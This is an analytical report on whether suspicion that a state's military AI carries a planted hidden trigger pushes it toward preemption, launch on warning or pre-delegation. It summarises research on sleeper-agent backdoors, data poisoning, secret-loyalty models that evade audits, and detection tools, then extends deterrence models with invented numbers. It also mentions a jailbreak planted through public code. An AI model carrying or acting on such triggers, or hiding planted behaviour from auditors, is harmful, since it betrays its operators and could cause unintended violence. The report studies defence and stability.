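# Whether suspected compromise of a state's own AI forces pushes it toward early use

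## What hidden triggers and early use mean

Armed forces have begun to use trained AI models to sort intelligence, rank targets and fly aircraft alongside a human pilot. A state's AI forces are the weapons, sensors and command systems that depend on such models. A rival who tampers with a model before its owner fields it can leave a hidden flaw in it, and the owner may begin to suspect this during a crisis. Whether that suspicion makes a state more likely to use its forces early is an open question, because no state has yet faced exactly that choice.

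Suppose two states are several days into a standoff over a disputed strait. One of them defends its coast with a few thousand autonomous drones and uses AI software to sort radar tracks and propose targets. Its intelligence service tells the leader, with moderate confidence, that the rival can switch off part of these forces. The service does not know which part, what signal would do it, or whether the rival intends to use it. The leader can wait, which lets the rival choose the moment. The leader can order a repair, but units would be out of action while engineers retrain or replace the suspect models. Standing down the suspect units would prevent them from acting in unintended ways, but it would also give the rival most of what it would gain by switching them off. The leader can also authorize local commanders, or the machines themselves, to fire if they lose contact with headquarters,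 or can strike first while all the forces still work.

### Disabled forces and turned forces

A hidden trigger is an input or condition, planted in advance, that makes an AI model switch to behaviour its owner does not want. The input could be a pattern painted on a ship's deck, a radio waveform, a phrase in an intercepted message, or a date. Until the trigger appears, the model behaves normally and passes the ordinary tests. The planter, meaning the state that put the trigger there, might have inserted it through the training data, a supplier, or a public model that a contractor built on. A hidden trigger can reach the model through its camera, so it does not need the network path that most cyberattacks need at the moment of use.

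Disabled forces fail to act. For example, drones stay on the ground, or tracking software stops detecting one type of missile. Turned forces act for whoever planted the trigger or against their owner. A drone could fire on its own side, or an advisory system could show its owner an attack that is not happening. Much military AI only gives advice, and IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a US policy institute, warns that such tools can produce unintended escalation even where a human remains formally in control.

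The Pentagon has already expressed a similar fear in writing, though about a supplier and not a rival state. In early 2026 it labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. In March its lawyers told a court that Anthropic could disable its technology, or alter the model's behaviour, before or during combat operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch", that it cannot see its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand (Axios' *Anthropic*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon, two votes to one, and called the fear reasonable. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that ruling and an earlier one, in which a judge in California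 found over the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. The litigation continues.

The quarrel began over contract terms, because Anthropic would not authorise Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat real intelligence of sabotage. Still, Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's point, made in its court papers, that the Pentagon was barring other contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. A military that has built its work around a model cannot drop it overnight, even after officially declaring it a risk, and the leader in the strait does not have six months to phase one out.

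### Three forms of early use

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Pre-delegation means authorizing lower commanders or machines in advance to fire under stated conditions. Preemption means attacking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. "Early use" covers all three, and its opposite is a ride-out posture, in which a state decides on retaliation only after an attack has landed.

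Ordinary planning is easy to mistake for pre-delegation. *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli's commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes the two by who has discretion. The American bomber crews that hit Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had almost none, because planners had already chosen the targets and weapons. A commander with pre-delegated authority has discretion within rules set earlier by superiors. An autonomous drone cleared to fire on whatever crosses a line has similar authority, but lacks a commander's sense of when not to use it.

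Use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to use a force now because it may not work later, pushes a state toward early use. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) list this among the ways AI might make war more tempting, describing a "use-them-or-lose-them" dynamic around military systems that are both powerful and vulnerable. They give it only half a sentence, so the explanation of the mechanism has to come from nuclear strategy.

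A second-strike force is one that can retaliate after absorbing an attack, such as missile submarines at sea. It has to survive counterforce attacks, which target weapons and command systems. A state that trusts its second strike can wait. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, an overview of emerging technologies, define strategic stability as the condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Suspected compromise can create that incentive. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders order, release or hold back nuclear weapons. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes a common argument in the literature that a state may become so alarmed about its command and control that it no longer trusts its ability to retaliate, and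 so launches first.

In that argument, the owner's belief about the force matters, whatever the force's real condition. Intrusions are hard to detect, and CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* treats that difficulty as a source of doubt about second-strike forces in its own right. Lindsay points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that rivals have reason to penetrate nuclear command for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. An owner who discovers an intrusion may be unable to tell which purpose it serves. Lindsay also stresses how hard it is to gain remote access and covert control, which is a reason not to assume that every suspicion is correct.

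### Always and never

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always fires when the proper authority orders it and never fires otherwise. These goals conflict. Locks, codes and two-person rules help prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but each adds a way for a genuine order to fail. Keeping weapons on high alert and delegating authority make it more likely that a genuine order will be carried out, but also that a weapon will go off when nobody at the top wanted it to.

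A hidden trigger can undermine either side of this bargain. If the owner fears that its forces will stop working, it will naturally want fewer locks, a shorter chain of command and more people able to fire. If it fears that they will turn against it, it will want more locks, each under human control. These remedies conflict, and the owner may not know which kind of trigger it has, or whether it has one at all. In the strait, the intelligence service mentioned only that forces could be switched off, which pushes the leader toward "always", perhaps wrongly.

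Distinguishing between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use helps separate the resulting dangers. In Schneider's account, nuclear use is deliberate when it is part of a state's strategy, whether to gain an advantage or to avoid defeat. It is inadvertent when a conventional war turns nuclear without anyone having intended it to, typically because one side mistakes a conventional attack for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. It is accidental when nobody decides to use the weapon, as when an order is misunderstood or a safety mechanism fails.

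A preemptive strike is deliberate. Launch on warning mostly raises the risk of inadvertent use, because the leader chooses to fire based on information that may be false. Schneider links this route to attacks that degrade a state's awareness of its situation. Pre-delegation raises the risk of accident. Schneider lists it with high alert among the conditions that make accidents more likely, and adds that the threat of cyber operations could itself drive states into those conditions. But some cases of pre-delegated use look more inadvertent than accidental, such as when a colonel mistakes a jammed radio link for the destruction of headquarters and chooses to fire on standing authority.

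These terms come from the study of nuclear weapons, but they also apply to other forces if one allows for the difference in scale. A drone squadron that fires by accident may sink a patrol boat, but the larger danger is how the other side interprets the incident.

### How far militaries depend on AI in late 2026

The heaviest use so far has been in finding targets and planning strikes. The United States opened its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, in late February 2026 and, by its commander's account, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credits Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges data streams and intelligence for commanders, with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than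 100,000 by September. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems.

The military depended on AI to help people choose targets, not to fly the missiles or order the war. But speed weakens the human check on those choices. On the campaign's first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings point to targeting data about nine years out of date, so the cause seems to have been old data rather than a corrupted model. Oktenli argues that the targeting cycle had become too fast to include a mandatory human check. If that is right, a planted error could go unnoticed in the same way.

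Autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 drone from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). The pilot gave "high-level directives" and did not steer the drone by hand (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). That month the US Navy announced its first deployment of a maritime drone to support a carrier strike group (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*).

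Most of the rest is still planned. The US Air Force has ordered two designs of drone wingman into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032, but it expects them to enter service only around the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, cites past proposals of three to eight drones per crewed fighter and a general's worry that the data will overwhelm pilots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planned command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027. Nuclear forces are further behind. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that putting AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as cybersecurity for nuclear command.

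Judging by the public record, which is mostly American, a hidden trigger that fired today would be more likely to slow or mislead the United States than to disarm it. The leader in the strait is a scenario for the 2030s, but militaries are now choosing the models and common software that leader would depend on.

### Why the evidence comes from nuclear command

There is no real case to study, so the closest experience is nuclear. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, gives the main reason for the comparison: in both settings a handful of people control overwhelming force, so compromising a few points could be catastrophic. Nuclear states have also spent decades worrying that an enemy might cut off or corrupt their command systems, and have left a record of their responses. Schneider notes that most analyses of cyber operations and nuclear weapons conclude that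 cyber operations make nuclear use more likely, while empirical work on past cyber operations, wargames and surveys finds little escalation.

AI forces differ from nuclear ones in at least three respects, and each changes what the nuclear evidence is worth.

Many units may run the same model. An attacker who wants to blind a varied network of sensors needs a separate way into each type, which Schneider counts as a real obstacle. An attacker facing a thousand drones that share one vision model doesn't have this obstacle. A nuclear power that doubts its silos can still rely on its submarines, but a single intelligence report about a shared model gives the owner reason to doubt every unit that runs it. The owner then has a fallback only if it has kept a trusted reserve, a part of the force that shares no models, software or suppliers with the suspect part. Sharing a model also means that a fix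 for one unit should work for all of them, but in a crisis this helps only if the fix is ready.

The model's workings are also opaque. Engineers can take a launch circuit apart and check it against a drawing, but a trained model consists of billions of learned numbers with no equivalent design to check them against. Experiments would have to show how well tests can find triggers, but an owner who cannot read the model line by line will struggle to prove that it has none. Suspicion may therefore last longer than it would with older hardware, and a rival might be able to create it by bluffing.

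The last difference is instead a reason to delay use, because an AI force can be turned against its owner as well as disabled. Nuclear strategists did worry about unauthorised launch, but use-or-lose pressure came from the fear of losing the force to a first strike or a severed command link. Torges observes that human subordinates can question or refuse a corrupted order, while a chain of obedient machines would carry it out. A state that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to keep its weapons on the ground, because sending them out early might set off a hidden trigger. Nuclear history is thus a better guide when a state fears that its force will be disabled than when it fears that the force has been turned. Where the second fear dominates, nuclear history probably overstates the pull toward early use.

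## What experiments show about finding hidden triggers

A government cannot read an AI model line by line, so it has to test it, and most of that testing has to happen before a crisis. Its knowledge of its own models on the first day of a standoff therefore depends on how well tests find triggers that somebody else has hidden. Researchers study this by planting triggers themselves and having human or automated auditors look for them. They mostly use language models, the kind that summarise intelligence and draft plans, and usually small ones. Evidence on image-recognition models, which are closer to what guides a drone, comes largely from one American research programme.

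### Cheap to plant, quiet in use

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, then either print a hostile phrase or write insecure code. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, but none of it removed the behaviour, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to train it away, made the triggers harder to detect.

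*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) later measured how much training text an attacker must tamper with to plant a behaviour in a model. It tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. The planted behaviour was a denial of service, so the result is more relevant to AI forces that have been disabled than to forces turned against their own state.

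At least one case comes from outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, which later let users get around its safety limits. Reaching a military's own classified training data would be harder and probably require an insider or a supplier.

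Ordinary use would not expose a poisoned model, so a unit could run one in exercises for years and see nothing odd. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) compared poisoned models with clean ones and found no loss of ability. On everyday prompts, the planted output appeared in at most 0.02 percent of samples, and only before the models had finished training.

Screening training data is an incomplete defence against hidden triggers because clean examples can help create them, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of an AI gaming its tests. The model trained on those examples alone gave harmful answers 6.7 percent of the time when the trigger was present, about the same as an untrained model. When they mixed in clean, contrasting examples, the rate rose to 15.7 percent with the trigger and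 did not change without it. In a harmless version, where the hidden behaviour was answering in German, the rate rose from zero to 72 percent.

The same poisoned batch had almost no effect in one training set but produced a hidden trigger in another, although most people would expect clean data to dilute the poison. An inspector who tests a supplier's data on its own could therefore find nothing wrong and still be wrong about the finished model. The models were small, and 15.7 percent is far too low for a dependable weapon, but the finding removes one reason a government might have had for confidence.

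### Auditing without knowing what to look for

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) comes closest to the situation of a government that fears its models serve somebody else. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage users toward extreme acts, such as political violence, on behalf of one politician. The models did this about 70 percent of the time in the circumstances that activated the behavior, and in at most one conversation in 40 otherwise.

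The auditors could only send text and read replies. They used five techniques, collected 30 replies for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge, and checked every apparent hit by hand. They detected nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which circumstances activated it. The detection rate rose above zero only when they knew the politician's name, and the best result was 17 percent, or five replies out of 30. On models whose poisoned data made up a smaller share of the training set, the rate never exceeded one reply in 30.

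A government in a standoff is better placed than most of these auditors because it already has a suspect and can ask about the rival by name. The 17 percent is also a share of replies, not of models, so an auditor who asks hundreds of questions has a fair chance of seeing something, though it is hard to know what it means. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor the full details of the loyalty, it drew loyal-looking behaviour from trained models in 40 to 50 percent of runs, but also from the smallest untrained model in 70 percent. An auditor who looks for loyalty to the rival may therefore see signs of it in a clean model.

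Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated samples of the data for concern, and five of the seven it rated most worrying were poisoned. At the lowest concentration of poison, one of three was. These numbers are tiny, and the method helps only an owner who has the data. Many organisations buy finished models and never see the data used to train them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger contest. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best additional tool. A newer technique from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to describe behaviours they have learned, beat the other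 methods on this benchmark and drew at least some correct description from 50 of the 56 models. But the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the contest did not test whether an auditor can tell if a model has one at all, which a government would have to find out first.

### What detection has achieved since 2024

Owners who can inspect a model's internals have better tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes a simple statistical test that MacDiarmid and colleagues ran on the *Sleeper Agents* models in 2024. Given a random triggered input and a random ordinary one, the test ranked the triggered input as more suspicious over 99 percent of the time. But it detects a trigger only when the model is processing it, so a leader cannot use it to check beforehand whether the fleet is compromised. Detection at that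 point might stop a drone that has been turned against its owner before it fires, but it does little for a drone that the trigger disables.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft does search for hidden triggers beforehand. It relies on poisoned models tending to memorise the poisoned data, and it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. According to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. This is the strongest evidence against pessimism about detection, but 13 clean models are few. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, may miss other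 kinds of backdoor, and has only been tried on language models.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the Microsoft approach on their own model and got only a weak signal. Their alternative trains a reference model to imitate the suspect model on harmless text, then looks for prompts on which the two diverge. They used it to rank 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored about 0.4 to 0.9 on eight models with planted triggers, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for a random order. The method assumes that the reference model is clean, which is awkward for a military that has built everything on one supplier's models.

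The longest test of detection is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers image recognition, language, game-playing agents and cybersecurity. Teams built detectors, and the programme ran them on models they had never seen. In one round on language models, four teams separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. Evaluators then tried those four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and performance varied widely, falling to about chance in the worst case. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of change made little difference. Detectors that worked in one domain also often failed in another, so good results on chat models are weak evidence that a detector would work on a drone's vision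 system.

Detecting that a model has been poisoned is also easier than finding the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark paper for the 2026 ICML conference, found techniques that can flag a poisoned model but none that reliably reveals the hidden behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that they already knew the bad action and only had to find its trigger. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

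### What a clean result is worth

So a government would enter a crisis with only an estimate of the probability that its AI forces were compromised. It might have an intelligence report, a supplier with a doubtful history and audit results, but none of these would settle the matter. Its initial estimate would be a judgement, because there is no record of past cases to count. Matsuoka searched the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident in which an implant had been planted, lain dormant and then caused destruction across many systems.

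Suppose the government puts the chance that its drone model contains a hidden trigger at 20 percent. It orders an audit that catches 70 percent of planted triggers and never raises a false alarm, and the audit finds nothing. Imagine 100 models in that position. Twenty have a trigger, and the audit catches 14 of them and misses six. The other 80 are clean and all pass. That makes 86 passes, six of them wrong:

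P(trigger | clean result) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.86 ≈ 7 percent

The audit has cut the suspicion by nearly two thirds, to 7 percent. Only a test that catches every trigger would bring it to zero. With the Microsoft scanner's catch rate of 36 out of 41, the suspicion would fall to about 3 percent. With an audit that catches one trigger in ten, it would be 18 percent, hardly better than with no audit. The government does not know the real catch rate, because researchers measured these rates on triggers they had made themselves. A second audit that also catches 70 percent would lower the suspicion from 7 percent to about 2 percent if the kinds of trigger it misses were unrelated to those the first misses. If both audits miss the same kinds, the second would not lower the suspicion any further.

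False alarms make a failed audit less conclusive. If the audit also flags one clean model in ten, eight of the 80 clean models fail along with 14 that have triggers. A model that fails then has a 64 percent chance of having a trigger, which is alarming but does not establish that it has one.

Even if tests find no hidden trigger in the model, there may be one elsewhere in the weapon. Matsuoka points out that a hidden instruction can be in a system's stored memory, its configuration or an added tool, and that testing a model in a chat window cannot guarantee how it will behave inside a different system.

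The remaining 7 percent risk applies to all units running the model at once. If 1,000 drones each had an independent 7 percent chance of failing, the owner could expect to lose about 70 of them and would almost never lose more than 100. If they all run the same suspect model, there is a 93 percent chance that the owner loses none to the trigger and a 7 percent chance that it loses all 1,000. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a commander can plan around only the first. How these odds affect the decision to strike depends on what other forces the state has.

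It seems safe to infer that clearing the suspicion once a crisis has begun would take longer than the hours a leader might have, although none of these experiments was designed to time an emergency audit. Scanning is quick, because the Microsoft scanner runs the model without retraining it and one scan covers every copy. But a negative scan is just another clean result, and the same arithmetic applies to it. After a positive scan, engineers would have to find the trigger, remove it and show that the repaired model still works. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a model may keep some of the vulnerability after treatment. Replacing the model avoids that difficulty but requires testing and installing another one.

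Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company learning in 2028 that its coding agent has been compromised for nine months, which makes everything the agent wrote in that time suspect. A military that made a similar discovery could doubt the software an AI tool helped write as well as the tool itself.

### Sabotage or a fault of training

A model may have a hidden trigger that no one planted, although the discussion so far assumes that someone did. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, warns that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, which has learned to pursue something other than what its developers intended. Misalignment can arise from ordinary training, without an adversary, and can stay hidden until the model meets conditions that its tests did not cover, which are common in war.

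Reese and colleagues found that their detectors kept flagging clean models that had learned false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. They call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and note that an attacker could exploit them just like planted ones. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was an instruction taken from a safety technique that developers use to keep bad habits learned in training from spreading. A developer with good intentions could create a hidden trigger this way without ever knowing it.

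Older weapons have failed in ways that could be mistaken for sabotage. CNAS notes that in 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software kept it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. If AI forces failed in these ways during a standoff, a state that had just been warned of sabotage could easily conclude from the first kind of failure that its forces had been disabled, and from the second that they had been turned against it.

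Engineers could sometimes tell sabotage from an accidental flaw. An arbitrary string of characters recovered as the trigger would be hard to explain as an accident, while a drone that fails whenever the sun is low has probably just learned badly. But a test can flag a model without recovering its trigger, and even a plainly deliberate trigger does not show who put it there. The rival would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, and the owner would have little beyond its intelligence service's word to counter the denial.

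## When suspicion makes early use rational

After testing its models, a state has a rough probability that its forces contain a trigger. To decide whether to strike, it also needs to estimate how likely its rival is to attack anyway. In the late 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, worked out how that estimate affects the decision, using the case of bombers caught on their runways. Political scientists later asked why rational states would fight at all when they could settle, and some became less worried about the advantage of going first. None of this work dealt with a force that its owner distrusts, but simple arithmetic extends the reasoning to that case.

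### Fear of the other side's fear

A state that does not want war may still attack because it thinks the other side is about to. The other side may be thinking the same, and each may know it. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether these fears could compound through a "multiplier" effect, turning a small initial chance of attack into a large one even between players who calculate rationally and understand their predicament. According to O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, the process in Schelling's model starts with each side's worry that the other will attack irrationally.

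A hypothetical example shows how a multiplier could work. Two states each see a 10 percent chance that the other will attack without good reason, perhaps because of a coup or a software fault. Neither knows how readily the other's government would strike out of fear. Half of all possible governments would never strike first. The rest would do so once their estimated chance of being attacked reached a breaking point, and these breaking points are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. At an estimate of 10 percent, 5 percent of possible governments would strike. Accounting for that raises each state's estimate to 14.5 percent, which pushes a few more governments past their breaking point. The estimate settles at about 18 percent, nearly double where it began, although no new event has occurred. If no government had a breaking point below 50 percent, the estimate would have stayed at 10 percent.

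Hidden triggers could contribute to this process in two ways. A drone that the rival might turn against its owner, or that might misfire on its own, adds to the initial 10 percent, and suspicion can also move the breaking point. Cimbala (2018), in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence*, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis as arguing that preemption could be the only rational reason to launch an all-out war, so a great deal depends on what each side thinks the other is about to do.

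### Critical risk

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the decision to two options, Strike and Wait. A state that strikes gets the outcome of a war it started. A state that waits gets either peace or the outcome of a war the other side started, and it doesn't know which. There is some probability of attack at which the two options are equally bad, and Ellsberg called it the critical risk. Below it the state should wait. If peace costs nothing, the formula is short:

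critical risk = cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first

Suppose a leader assigns a loss of 60 to striking first and a loss of 80 to being struck first. The critical risk is then 75 percent, so a leader who thinks an attack is 70 percent likely should still wait. These losses measure how the leader weighs one gamble against another, not the number of casualties. In this case, the leader would be indifferent between starting the war and taking a 75 percent chance of being struck first.

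If striking first is no better than being struck, the critical risk reaches 100 percent, and the state should wait even when it is certain of attack. Ellsberg wanted American forces to push the Soviet Union toward that position, and he recommended weapons, such as missile submarines, that were hard to destroy but added little to an American first strike.

Ellsberg's example of a bad choice was a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. They would have done little to weaken a Soviet surprise attack, which could have destroyed them on the ground, but they would have done great damage if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would have had more to fear from waiting and the United States more to gain from going first, so both critical risks would have fallen. Ellsberg thought Schelling's reciprocal fear mattered most when both were low. An AI force with a trigger that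 the rival has not yet used resembles those missiles because, as long as the force still works, it is worth a good deal if its owner moves first and much less if its owner moves second.

The critical risk also falls when the state expects to lose something by staying at peace. If it would lose 20 in allies or territory, subtracting that 20 from both of the other losses lowers the critical risk from 75 percent (60 ÷ 80) to 67 percent (40 ÷ 60).

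O'Neill points out that Ellsberg's model is a decision model, not a game. Ellsberg assumed a probability of attack, whereas a game theorist would have derived it from the rival's reasoning. Assuming the probability is convenient for a leader who has an intelligence estimate, but the formula can't be used to check whether that estimate makes sense.

### When no bargain holds

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason states may fail to reach it is that neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other.

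The condition under which this destroys every settlement is exact. Suppose the owner in the strait has a 60 percent chance of winning if it attacks and a 40 percent chance if the rival attacks first, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 15 percent of what is in dispute. The owner will not accept less than 45 percent of the prize, since it could expect 60 minus 15 by attacking. By the same reasoning the rival will not leave it more than 55 percent. Any division between those figures holds. The range disappears when the gap between the owner's two chances of winning is larger than the two sides' costs added together:

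p(first) − p(second) > cost to A + cost to B

Here the gap is 20 points and the costs add up to 30, so peace is possible. Suppose both sides learn that a trigger would cut the owner's chance to 25 percent if the rival moved first. If the owner's forces still work today, the gap grows to 35 points, and under any division at least one side would gain by a surprise attack. But if the trigger would also cut the owner's chance when it attacks first, from 60 to 45 percent, the gap is 20 points again. The trigger then leads to a settlement rather than a war, but every stable division is worse for the owner than before, leaving it with 30 to 40 percent.

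Fearon doubted that the extreme case, in which one side would attack however the dispute was settled, explains many real wars. Even in July 1914, European leaders did not reason this way, though they held strong views about the advantage of attacking first. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then, and first-strike advantages became a concern only late in the crisis. Fearon thought such advantages usually make war more likely by narrowing the range of settlements, which leaves less room for bluff and error. The earlier peace is less reassuring for AI forces, because an intelligence report can create a first-strike advantage overnight, in the middle of a standoff, between states that had been at peace the day before.

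A declining state may also attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon treats this as a separate problem, preventive war, in which a state whose power is about to fall may fight now because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Its rising rival would like to promise restraint but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Powell (2006) argues that preventive and preemptive war share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A working trigger could produce such a shift in minutes, without a shot being fired, and the owner of the compromised forces might then lose the strait in negotiations.

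### Why a first-strike advantage may not be enough

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, describes a class of games that stay completely stable even though going first is an advantage. Four general conditions ensure this, and Powell concluded that the usual reasoning focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one factor among several. Fearon cites this work against Schelling, as an argument that the reciprocal fear of surprise attack does not arise between rational adversaries.

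*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) extends the result to more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis is completely stable if the risk of war needed to justify a first strike is larger than (M − 1)/M, which is two-thirds for three powers and three-quarters for four.

A rough argument for two powers shows where such a fraction could come from. Suppose both agree on the odds, and each will strike only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to go first. Fear cannot then drive both to strike, because they cannot both be more likely than not to go first. If their thresholds differ, the same result holds as long as the two add up to more than 100 percent. This fits Ellsberg's remark about low critical risks on both sides.

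Powell's argument assumes that both states agree on the odds. O'Neill describes the 1989 game as one of complete information, but a hidden trigger is secret by design. The owner may put the chance of compromise at 50 percent while the suspected saboteur knows that the trigger is there, or that the story is a bluff. With such different information, each state can think the other is about to attack. Powell's result is therefore good evidence that a first-strike advantage alone does not make war rational, but weaker evidence that a crisis over suspected sabotage would not escalate.

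### A force that may be compromised

The following model adds suspicion to Ellsberg's formula. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it comes from none of the works above.

Let q be the probability that the owner's force is compromised, and s the probability that a compromised force still works if the owner uses it now. The owner loses 0 if there is peace. As before, it loses 60 if it strikes first with a working force and 80 if it is struck while its own force works. It loses 100 if it is struck while its force is disabled, or if it strikes first and its force fails. In the model, a rival that attacks uses the trigger, and the trigger works.

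A strike goes wrong only if the force is compromised and also fails today, which has probability q × (1 − s) and adds 40 to the cost. Being struck is worse by 20 if the force is compromised. So:

expected cost of striking now = 60 + 40 × q × (1 − s)

expected cost of being struck = 80 + 20 × q

The critical risk is the first divided by the second. With no suspicion, it is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 percent. Suppose the owner puts the probability of compromise, q, at 0.5. If a compromised force would certainly work today, the critical risk falls to 60 ÷ 90, or 67 percent. If it would certainly fail today, the critical risk rises to 80 ÷ 90, or 89 percent. The same suspicion can therefore make the owner quicker or slower to strike, depending on s.

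The two effects cancel when s is 0.625. Suspicion adds 40 × (1 − s) to the loss from striking for every 20 it adds to the loss from being struck. The ratio of the two losses stays at 75 percent if the first addition is 15, three-quarters of the second, as it is at this value of s. Suspicion then makes no difference to the decision, whether q is 5 percent or 95 percent. At higher values of s, suspicion strengthens the case for striking.

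The bad outcomes are worse if the rival might turn the force against its owner, because the owner's weapons would join the attack. Raising both 100s to 140 to reflect this gives critical risks of 55 percent if the force would work today and 91 percent if it would not. The table shows the critical risk for several levels of suspicion.

| Chance of compromise (q) | May be disabled, works today | May be disabled, fails today | May be turned, works today | May be turned, fails today |
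|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 7% | 74% | 77% | 71% | 78% |
| 20% | 71% | 81% | 65% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 55% | 91% |

Most of these shifts are small. An owner whose suspicion falls from 20 to 7 percent after a clean audit has almost the same threshold as one with no suspicion. Even at 50 percent suspicion, a force that might be disabled changes the decision only for a leader who already puts the chance of attack between 67 and 75 percent. A leader who puts it at 30 percent should wait in every case in the table.

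Suspicion favours striking, then, only if the owner expects the force to work now and fail later. This is nearly always true of a missile in a silo, because the threat is to the silo and launching the missile removes it from danger. A drone, however, carries its suspect model with it when it takes off. If the trigger is a pattern on the decks of the rival's ships, the drones will meet it on the way to their targets, and s is close to zero for an attack on those ships. If it is a radio signal, the rival can send it a few seconds after the first launch, and s depends on how much damage the drones do before then. Only a trigger that takes hours to use, or one the rival can no longer reach once fighting begins, closely resembles the threat to a silo. The nuclear literature therefore probably overstates the incentive for early use, even for AI forces that a rival can only disable.

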